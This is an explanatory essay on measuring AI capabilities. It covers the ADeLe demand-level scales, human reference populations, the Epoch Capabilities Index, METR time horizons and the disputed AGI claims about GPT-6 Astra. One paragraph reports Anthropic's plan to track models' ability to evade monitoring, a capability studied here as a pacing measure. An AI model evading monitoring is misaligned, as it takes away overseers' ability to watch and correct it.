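GPT-5's ten ability scores depend partly on how hard the assessor's questions are. One solution is to rate the difficulty of each question before any system answers it, then describe a system by the difficulty it can handle. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) built scales this way in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* and tried them on 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They call the rated questions ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

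A demand level is how much of one ability a question requires. In a psychology puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle is level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle where the test-taker gets a list of facts about As, Bs, Cs and Ds and must work out which As must be Es might be level 4 for logic and level 0 for understanding other minds.

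### Writing the rubrics

Each of the 18 rubrics describes one kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, attention and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability.

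Volume matters because a test can combine many easy problems into one hard one. A model that gets each simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. Atypicality is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, so a low rating is a sign of possible contamination. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each question is to guess, and a four-option multiple-choice question gets 75 out of 100.

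Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 to 5+, and gives three example questions for each level. These anchor items show a rater how a 3 differs from a 4. Zhou and colleagues found them very useful both to people and to the language model that did most of the rating.

For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 also correspond approximately to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues used statistics on how many people reach each stage to estimate that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l. That is one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. They then applied this rule of thumb to all 18 scales, so that a 4 in logic would be as rare as a 4 in chemistry. They left testing this on people to future work.

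The paper formally defines a question's level as the highest l for which at least 95% of random samples of 10^l people would include someone who answers it correctly. This must be a mistake for the lowest l, since larger samples are more likely to include a correct answer. With that correction, level 3 covers questions that between 0.3% and 3% of people can answer, which fits the rule of thumb.

Zhou and colleagues also want ratios between levels to be meaningful, so that a level 6 question would demand twice as much as a level 3 question. This is harder to defend because "twice the level" has no clear interpretation. By their own rule, each added level means a tenfold drop in the number of people who succeed, so a thousand times fewer people could answer the level 6 question than the level 3 question.

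### Rating 16,108 questions

The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of which were presented at AI conferences in 2024. Zhou and colleagues sampled up to 500 questions per task. They removed questions that seemed ambiguous or had doubtful answer keys, and those on which two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. This left 16,108 of 21,996 questions. GPT-4o then rated each one on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to do the same work.

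To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took a majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called r_WG, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance expected if raters chose levels at random:

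r_WG = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random ratings)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers generally consider anything above 0.7 good. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83 before their discussions. Agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

These numbers are compatible with large disagreements. Random ratings on a six-level scale have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.9. Two raters who always disagreed by exactly one level would have a variance of 0.5, and so an r_WG of 1 − 0.5/2.9, or about 0.83. GPT-4o could therefore average 0.86 while typically being almost a full level away from the human consensus. A full level is meant to represent a tenfold difference in how many people can answer.

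All five raters co-wrote the paper, so people who know the rubrics less well might agree less. Even these raters sometimes misread terms, lacked the expertise to judge the hardest questions, or could not explain their ratings afterwards. But the method does not depend on one company's model. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, averaged 0.83 against the human consensus, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.74.

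### From answers to an ability score

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the next steps with Llama-3.1-405B, the largest of the Meta models they tested, and its knowledge of natural science. After running the model on all the questions, they kept the 3,785 for which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural-science knowledge. This stops a question that is mainly a hard logic puzzle from counting as a test of chemistry. They then worked out the model's success rate at each demand level and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 1 for easy questions to near 0 for hard ones. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the standard form:

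P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's demand level, θ is the system's ability, and a is how steeply success falls as demand rises. When b equals θ, the probability of success is exactly one half, so ability is the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science is 4.3.

A model with an ability of 4.3 may still miss some questions below that level. If a were 1, for example, it would answer 91% of questions at level 2, 79% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. By the rule of thumb, about one person in 2,000 can answer a question at level 4.3.

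The main advantage of an ability score over an ordinary benchmark score is that it does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the model's success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would not change.

The score could still change if the tester used different questions at the same levels. A level 4 chemistry question that also requires level 4 logic is probably harder than one that requires almost no logic, but both count as level 4 for natural science. A battery with more of the logic-heavy questions would make the same model look less knowledgeable. Zhou and colleagues' example shows only that ability doesn't depend on the mix of levels, although they describe it as invariant to the distribution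 of tasks.

The battery also has very few good questions above level 5, and the best models still answered a fair share of those at level 5 correctly, so the curve has to extend beyond the data. To make the curve fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero, and give it half the total weight in the fit. Any ability score above 5 depends partly on that choice. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, which answered 84% of the whole battery correctly. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and the scale would need harder questions to tell them apart. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same paper, proposes a second rubric that would divide 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

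Repeating the procedure for all 18 scales gives a model's capability profile. Across the 15 models profiled, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last. A high score on the scale for recognising the limits of one's own knowledge means that the model answers questions that require this ability, not that its stated confidence is accurate.

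### Predicting success on new questions

Because abilities and demands are on the same scale, comparing them gives a rough prediction of how well a model will perform. One small DeepSeek reasoning model (R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B) has abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logic and 4.2 for learning and abstraction. A typical question from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K has demands of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model scored 90.5%. The olympiad benchmark OlymMATH Hard has demands of around 4 or 5, and the model scored 13.3%. Both test "mathematical reasoning", so someone who saw only one score could conclude that the model reasons very well or hardly at all.

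For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, for each language model. Each forest uses a question's 18 demand levels and its guessability to estimate the probability that the language model will answer correctly. They compared this method with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict success from the full text.

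The comparison had three stages of increasing difficulty. The predictors first faced new questions from tasks they had seen in training, then questions from entirely new tasks, and finally questions from entirely new benchmarks. The preprint reports these averages, which give more weight to more accurate language models:

| Test questions | Measure | Demand levels | Word summary | Trained Llama |
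|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | ECE | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | ECE | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | ECE | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels were no better than the trained Llama at distinguishing successes from failures, though their probabilities were better calibrated. Once the ratings existed, training took about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The demand levels had an advantage in distinguishing successes from failures on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, the word summary did slightly worse than chance, presumably because words that went with easy questions in one benchmark went with hard ones in another.

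How well the predictions work on new benchmarks matters most to someone deciding whether to use a model for a new kind of work, and there they are weaker for strong models than the average suggests. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the demand levels had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.70 for the trained Llama. The demand levels were still much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.02 against 0.10. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to a lack of very hard questions, since such questions would make failures easier to predict.

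GPT-4o rated the questions, helped grade the answers, and was one of the 15 models in the study, which could have affected the results. It was also the most predictable of the models, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. If GPT-4o tends to rate questions it would get wrong as demanding, its ratings would predict its own failures especially well. However, it was also the most predictable model under the other two methods, which did not use its ratings. A likelier source of bias is that the study removed questions when graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer, which probably made the model's results tidier.

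A system can also fail a question well within its ability. For example, an adviser may turn down good bets because it is too cautious, or take bad ones because it is too reckless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore extended the rubrics to tendencies such as risk aversion, and replaced the single S-curve with a hill-shaped one, on which success is most likely when the tendency falls within a range that suits the question. They also tested a system's tendency to talk at length about things it does not know. Abilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either alone, so a profile of abilities alone will miss some failures.

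### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Rating the questions also shows whether a benchmark tests what its creators say it tests. Zhou and colleagues require a benchmark to be both sensitive and specific. It is sensitive if its questions cover a good range of levels on the ability it is meant to measure, with a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is specific if the average demand for every other ability is below 2.

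None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions for everything it claimed to measure. Only five were sensitive to even one of the abilities they claimed. A few examples show how they missed:

| Benchmark | Claims to test | Demands that vary enough to be measured |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied and social science knowledge |
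| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Applied science knowledge |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logic, abstraction, attention, picking out relevant information |

In MedCalcBench, for instance, models calculate a medical value from a patient's details. The calculations vary little in difficulty, but the amount of text to search varies a lot. A high score therefore shows mainly that a model can find the right numbers. Anyone who used the score for the "mathematics" part of a taxonomy would be recording the wrong ability.

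The two conditions are strict, and a benchmark that fails them can still be useful. A test made up entirely of level 4 logic questions would fail the sensitivity condition because its difficulty does not vary, but it could be ideal for checking whether a system has reached level 4. The thresholds of 2 and 1 are judgement calls, and so is how a claim such as "problem-solving" is translated into the 18 scales. The ratings are better evidence of a misleading label than of a useless benchmark.

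### Choosing a reference population

The rule that each level is ten times rarer than the last is a guess until somebody compares it with human results. The usual source would be the human baselines that benchmark creators publish, but these are often missing or poorly described. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports of 101 benchmarks for models that can interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those included how much time people had. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report the number of participants in the baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and how long they had, or explain why they give no baseline.

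Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and others that found further problems with human baselines. Samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models took different sets of questions, and reports left out the uncertainty. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, propose measuring every question against the same group, the population of the whole world. If p is the share of that population who would answer correctly, the question's level is

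L = −log_B(p)

where B is the factor by which success falls from one level to the next. With B = 10, a question that 2% of the world can answer is at level 1.7, because −log₁₀(0.02) = 1.7. If the reference group is one in which 20% succeed, such as pupils who have just studied the topic, the same question is at level 0.7. Neither the question nor any AI system has changed, but a system that can just manage it has lost a whole level.

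A fixed correction cannot convert levels from one group to another, because the difference between groups varies by question. Pupils may be ten times as likely as the average person to answer an algebra question correctly, but no more likely to answer a cooking question correctly. Changing the reference group from pupils to the whole world would then raise the algebra question by one level and leave the cooking question's level unchanged. Scores based on skilled adults, on people with an upper secondary education and on everyone alive are therefore on different scales, even if the formula is the same.

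Using the whole world's population means including babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues admit that this makes "human level" easier for AI to reach. But even if a quarter of the population could not answer any of the questions, leaving them out would lower every level by only 0.12. The logarithm squeezes ordinary abilities together, so the scale is much better at showing how rare an exceptional ability is than at telling a weak system from an average one. A question that 90% of people can answer is only about a quarter of a level below one that 50% can answer, while a full level separates 1% from 0.1%.

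The starting point of the scale also varies between papers. A question that 2% of people can answer is at level 1.7 by Romero and colleagues' formula, 2.7 by the rule of thumb in the *Nature* paper, and 2.2 by a third version that Romero and colleagues use to compare their estimates with the original levels. The number of levels between two questions is the same in all three versions, but "level 2" without a stated version could mean a question that 1% of people can answer or one that 10% can.

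### Using a language model to estimate the world's score

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate the results. They started with public data from five tests, including PISA (for 15-year-olds), TIMSS (mathematics and science for younger pupils) and ICAR (a free reasoning test). In one PISA question, pupils have to work out how fast a man is walking from a formula that relates his steps per minute to the length of his stride. In the PISA sample, 19% of pupils got it right. Given the question, that percentage and a description of the pupils, the language model estimates what share of people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling and health and for how much people forget after leaving school.

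To check whether language models can make this kind of adjustment, Romero and colleagues gave five models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the result of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. The last column below shows the average error from assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup.

| Test | Average error of the five models | Error with no adjustment |
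|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

On ICAR, the best model cut the error by more than half. On TIMSS, three of the five models did worse than no adjustment, and the other two were barely better. All five were also worse than the unadjusted figures at ranking the questions by difficulty. Their estimates correlated with the true results at 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted figures. Romero and colleagues conclude that the errors are low and that the method preserves the ranking of questions, but their results support this for ICAR and not for TIMSS.

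The errors matter more for hard questions. If half of people can answer a question, a 12-point error moves the question by only about 0.1 of a level. If 15% can answer it, the same error could put it anywhere from level 0.6 to level 1.5. For the question that 2% can answer, even ICAR's three-point error would be larger than the 2% itself.

Estimating the world's results is also harder than this check suggests. In the check, the subgroup is part of the full sample, so the two results are bound to be fairly similar. The world's true results are unknown, and the models' estimates of them varied widely. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek V3.1's world estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by an average of 9 points, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. If 60% of pupils can answer a question and the models adjust downwards by these amounts, DeepSeek's estimate would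 place the question at level 0.3 and the others' would place it at 0.8.

The models also estimate results much better for some countries than for others. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters. The correlation between estimated and actual results was about 0.59 in the cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02, or practically none, in the cluster that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues therefore argue that the method becomes less reliable in a predictable way, rather than randomly, as cultural distance grows. This helps explain the errors, but a scale based on the whole world also has to work for countries in the second cluster.

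Better human data would help more than a better language model. The two largest ICAR samples had average ages of about 25, and in one of them most participants were students and about three quarters were in the United States. Another of the five tests had only 189 participants, all from the United States and Britain. Samples of that size give almost no information about the upper levels. If one person in a thousand can answer a question, there is an 83% chance that nobody in a random group of 189 can.

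### Whether one step means the same thing on every scale

Romero and colleagues then compared the levels that a language model assigned using the ADeLe rubrics with the estimated world results. If the original rule were right, success would fall about tenfold with each level on every scale. They estimated the actual factor for each group of scales:

| Demand | Estimated fall in success per level |
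|---|---|
| Volume | 32-fold |
| Attention | 17-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1-fold |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3-fold |

On these figures, going up three levels makes a question about five times rarer in quantitative and logical reasoning, not a thousand times, and more than 30,000 times rarer in volume. A 4 for logic and a 4 for attention would represent very different achievements, even though the profile would look balanced. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some levels up or down and writing harder questions for the scales that are too flat.

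The exact factors are not reliable enough to replace the rule of ten. Each comes from a line through at most five averages, and language models estimated the world results behind those averages. The line for understanding other minds slopes the wrong way, making harder questions appear easier, probably because there were too few examples. School tests also contain hardly any questions that only one person in 10,000 can answer, which may make success seem to fall more slowly with difficulty than it does. Still, the factors differ so much that equal levels on different scales should not be treated as equally rare without better human data.

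### Difficulty for people and for machines

A scale based on human success assumes that questions hard for people are also hard for machines, but there are obvious exceptions. Very few people know the date of a minor medieval battle, but a language model may have read it many times. The ADeLe preprint opens with the opposite case, that models can solve very hard university mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic.

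Romero and colleagues reply that human and machine errors are correlated when the measure of difficulty is good. They point to studies of simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, and to a finding by the research group METR that AI systems succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. In both cases, success rates fell along an S-shaped curve. The ADeLe predictions also support this, since demand levels written with people in mind helped predict the results of 15 language models, even on new benchmarks.

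This evidence supports using the levels to predict which questions a model will get wrong, but it doesn't show that a model with an ability of 4 is as capable as the best person in a thousand. Suppose a thousand people are given a thousand level 4 questions, and exactly one of them can answer each question. A model with an ability of 4 would answer about 500. If the same person can answer all the questions, that person beats the model. But if every question has a different solver, as might happen with specialised knowledge, nobody gets more than one right and the model beats everyone. The success rate for each question is the same in both cases, so turning an ability level into a percentile requires giving the same people the whole set of questions.

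## From benchmark results to a place on a taxonomy

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. That sounds like at least Level 3 ("Expert") on the Levels of AGI scale. But to give Astra a general rating of Level 3 because of this score, someone would have to assume four things:

- The score reflects Astra's own mathematical ability, and not leaked answers or unusually helpful software around the model.
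- The problems are a fair sample of mathematics.
- At least 90% of adults with the relevant skill would do worse on them.
- Astra does equally well on most other cognitive tasks.

Someone who is 80% sure of each assumption, with unrelated doubts about each, should be only 41% sure that all four hold.

The last assumption is usually the weakest. Most taxonomies count abilities that a mathematics test can't measure, such as remembering last week's conversation or noticing that a customer is upset. A benchmark also becomes less informative once models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. Astra's successors can gain at most 2.4 points on Tier 4, however much better they are at mathematics.

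Low scores can be just as hard to interpret. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. If skilled office workers average 30% on the same tasks, Astra is probably better than most of them, and if they average 90%, it is much worse. An average alone would not be enough to award Level 3, because finding the 90th percentile requires the distribution of human scores.

Combining many benchmarks deals with some of these problems. It covers more abilities, and harder tests can take over when easier ones saturate.

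### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one capability score based on its results across many benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho and colleagues, which models the score of model m on benchmark b as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Zhou and colleagues fitted the same S-shaped curve, but they rated difficulty beforehand with a rubric, whereas the ECI infers it from how well models did. The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together, by computer, to best reproduce a large table of results.

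Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B link A and C. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that this makes it possible to estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks.

It also shows why saturated tests add little information. If α is 0.1, two models with capabilities of 169 and 174 have expected scores of 48% and 60% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, their expected scores are 98.0% and 98.8%, a gap that a few badly written questions could hide.

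In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. A week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. A year earlier, it had scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the ranges for newer models are about as wide, a five-point lead is meaningful but not overwhelming.

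None of these numbers corresponds to a level of AGI. The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty score would not change its predictions. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fable 5.2's score of 174 therefore means that it is 24 points ahead of GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People can be placed on the scale only if they take the same benchmarks.

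A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, and it depends on the choice of tests. Astra set a record on one index. On Artificial Analysis's combined index, however, it initially scored 61, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI ability in human working time. It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols,

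P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The paper estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

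A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The model may finish them much sooner or fail, so the figure doesn't mean that it can be left to work for 27 hours. Horizons are also far shorter when users need higher reliability. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Astra's horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% reliability to 70 minutes at 80%. If the curve kept the same shape, the horizon at 99% would be about 19 seconds, but that extrapolation goes well beyond what the data can support. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

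Long horizons are also hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly saturated the tasks, few of the remaining ones were long, and many of those had human times that were guessed, not measured. The harder tasks in the November update were meant to help.

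The biggest doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to other work. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The November update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

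*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizons implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. The estimates are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and the companies' staff may give AI messier tasks than METR does. But someone deciding what work to give AI would care most about the messy tasks.

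Time horizons don't translate into AGI levels either, because how long a task takes doesn't show what share of people can do it. Almost anyone can address a thousand envelopes by hand, though it takes days, while a chess master may need only seconds to find a move that most players would never find. Even a one-year horizon on software tasks would be weak evidence about social cognition, and no taxonomy specifies how many hours count as "Expert".

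### What Anthropic proposes to measure

A company deciding whether to slow down may not need an AGI level. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based on measurements such as pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

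*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, publishes the company's own loss curve and explains why loss is not enough. Loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary of the post, compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it.

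Kaplan's other two objections are about how developers might respond if loss became a limit. They could shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Anthropic therefore proposes to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The measures of evasion and research speedup are more useful than an AGI level for deciding when to pause, because they concern particular dangers and none of the four external taxonomies has a category for evading monitoring. But Anthropic would be measuring itself, and its version of the ECI uses some internal benchmarks that outsiders can't run.

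### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." He told an interviewer that people might look back on this period as when AGI was created, and that he thought "we're there". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the launch remark was a claim about history, and that Brockman did not say Astra had passed a test. According to 虎嗅网, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

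Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote more bluntly three days after the launch that AGI had arrived and that it had taken only four years to get from ChatGPT to Astra. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) notes that this story also benefits Nvidia, because it implies that buying more computing power produces greater intelligence.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both statements a week after the launch. The society represents researchers who were using the term AGI long before the large AI companies were. The paper notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compares Astra with many tests that researchers have proposed. These include the Turing test, tests of creativity, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which asks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do. Another, from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, sets ten very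 different tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

The comparison finds evidence for several of the abilities researchers have proposed, but others remain untested on Astra. For the Turing test, it uses results from earlier GPT models. Some tests need a body, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra is also untested against OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026), a news site, notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of tasks from paid occupations.

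The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it.

### One model, two scores

The most widely quoted evidence for the claim was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the test, gives results for two harnesses:

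| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. TNW reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,000.

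OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's products keep that reasoning. When OpenAI made the harness keep it too and condense long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The foundation used a plain harness to expose models' weaknesses and make comparisons between models fairer.

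Both scores are reasonable to use. The adapter's score is the better guide to what a customer using the same settings would get, and Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with models tested the same way. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% on the private games with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

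Other harnesses have also produced reported scores of 95% or more, which makes the 99.9% weaker evidence of AGI. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. The paper reports 95% for Sol, so the same model scored 13%, 38% or 95% on the public games depending on the harness. The 95% is unverified, and the team reran the games with low scores and kept the better result. Strands Agents, a maker of harness software, also reports raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%.

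A harness that tells a model to work like a physicist adds some of its designers' insight, whereas OpenAI's adapter mostly keeps the model's earlier reasoning available. Astra's 99.9% is therefore better evidence of Astra's ability than the 95% is of Sol's. But if older models can score nearly 100% with enough help, a score of 100% can't be what distinguishes AGI from earlier systems.

The percentages measure efficiency, not the share of puzzles solved. The benchmark compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The private games may be harder or easier than the ones OpenAI used, but if the estimate holds for them too, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard harness.

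### The case for and against

The best argument for Huang and Brockman uses the foundation's own definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of the levels, in games that nobody had explained to it. Language models were supposed to be bad at learning unfamiliar tasks. Greg Kamradt of the foundation called the result "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published. Astra also did extremely well in mathematics and scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

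A more radical argument is that AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general because people could ask them to do almost anything. On this view Astra is certainly an AGI, and so were those early models, even though they couldn't reliably multiply. Levels of AGI makes the same distinction and would rate them "Emerging". Most people who ask whether AGI has arrived probably mean something more capable.

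The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop says there isn't yet enough evidence. The foundation's games test one kind of learning, while the definition covers "any skill". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, credits Astra with building symbolic models of the games, which he has long said AI would need to do. But he doubts how robust this ability is and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Astra's score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, fits that expectation, though without a human baseline it doesn't show that Astra is worse than professionals.

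Some critics set a standard above human ability. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and learn better from less reading. Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first complaint is compatible with AGI if AGI means matching people. His second is a better objection, but it needs a test of creativity rather than one expert's impression.

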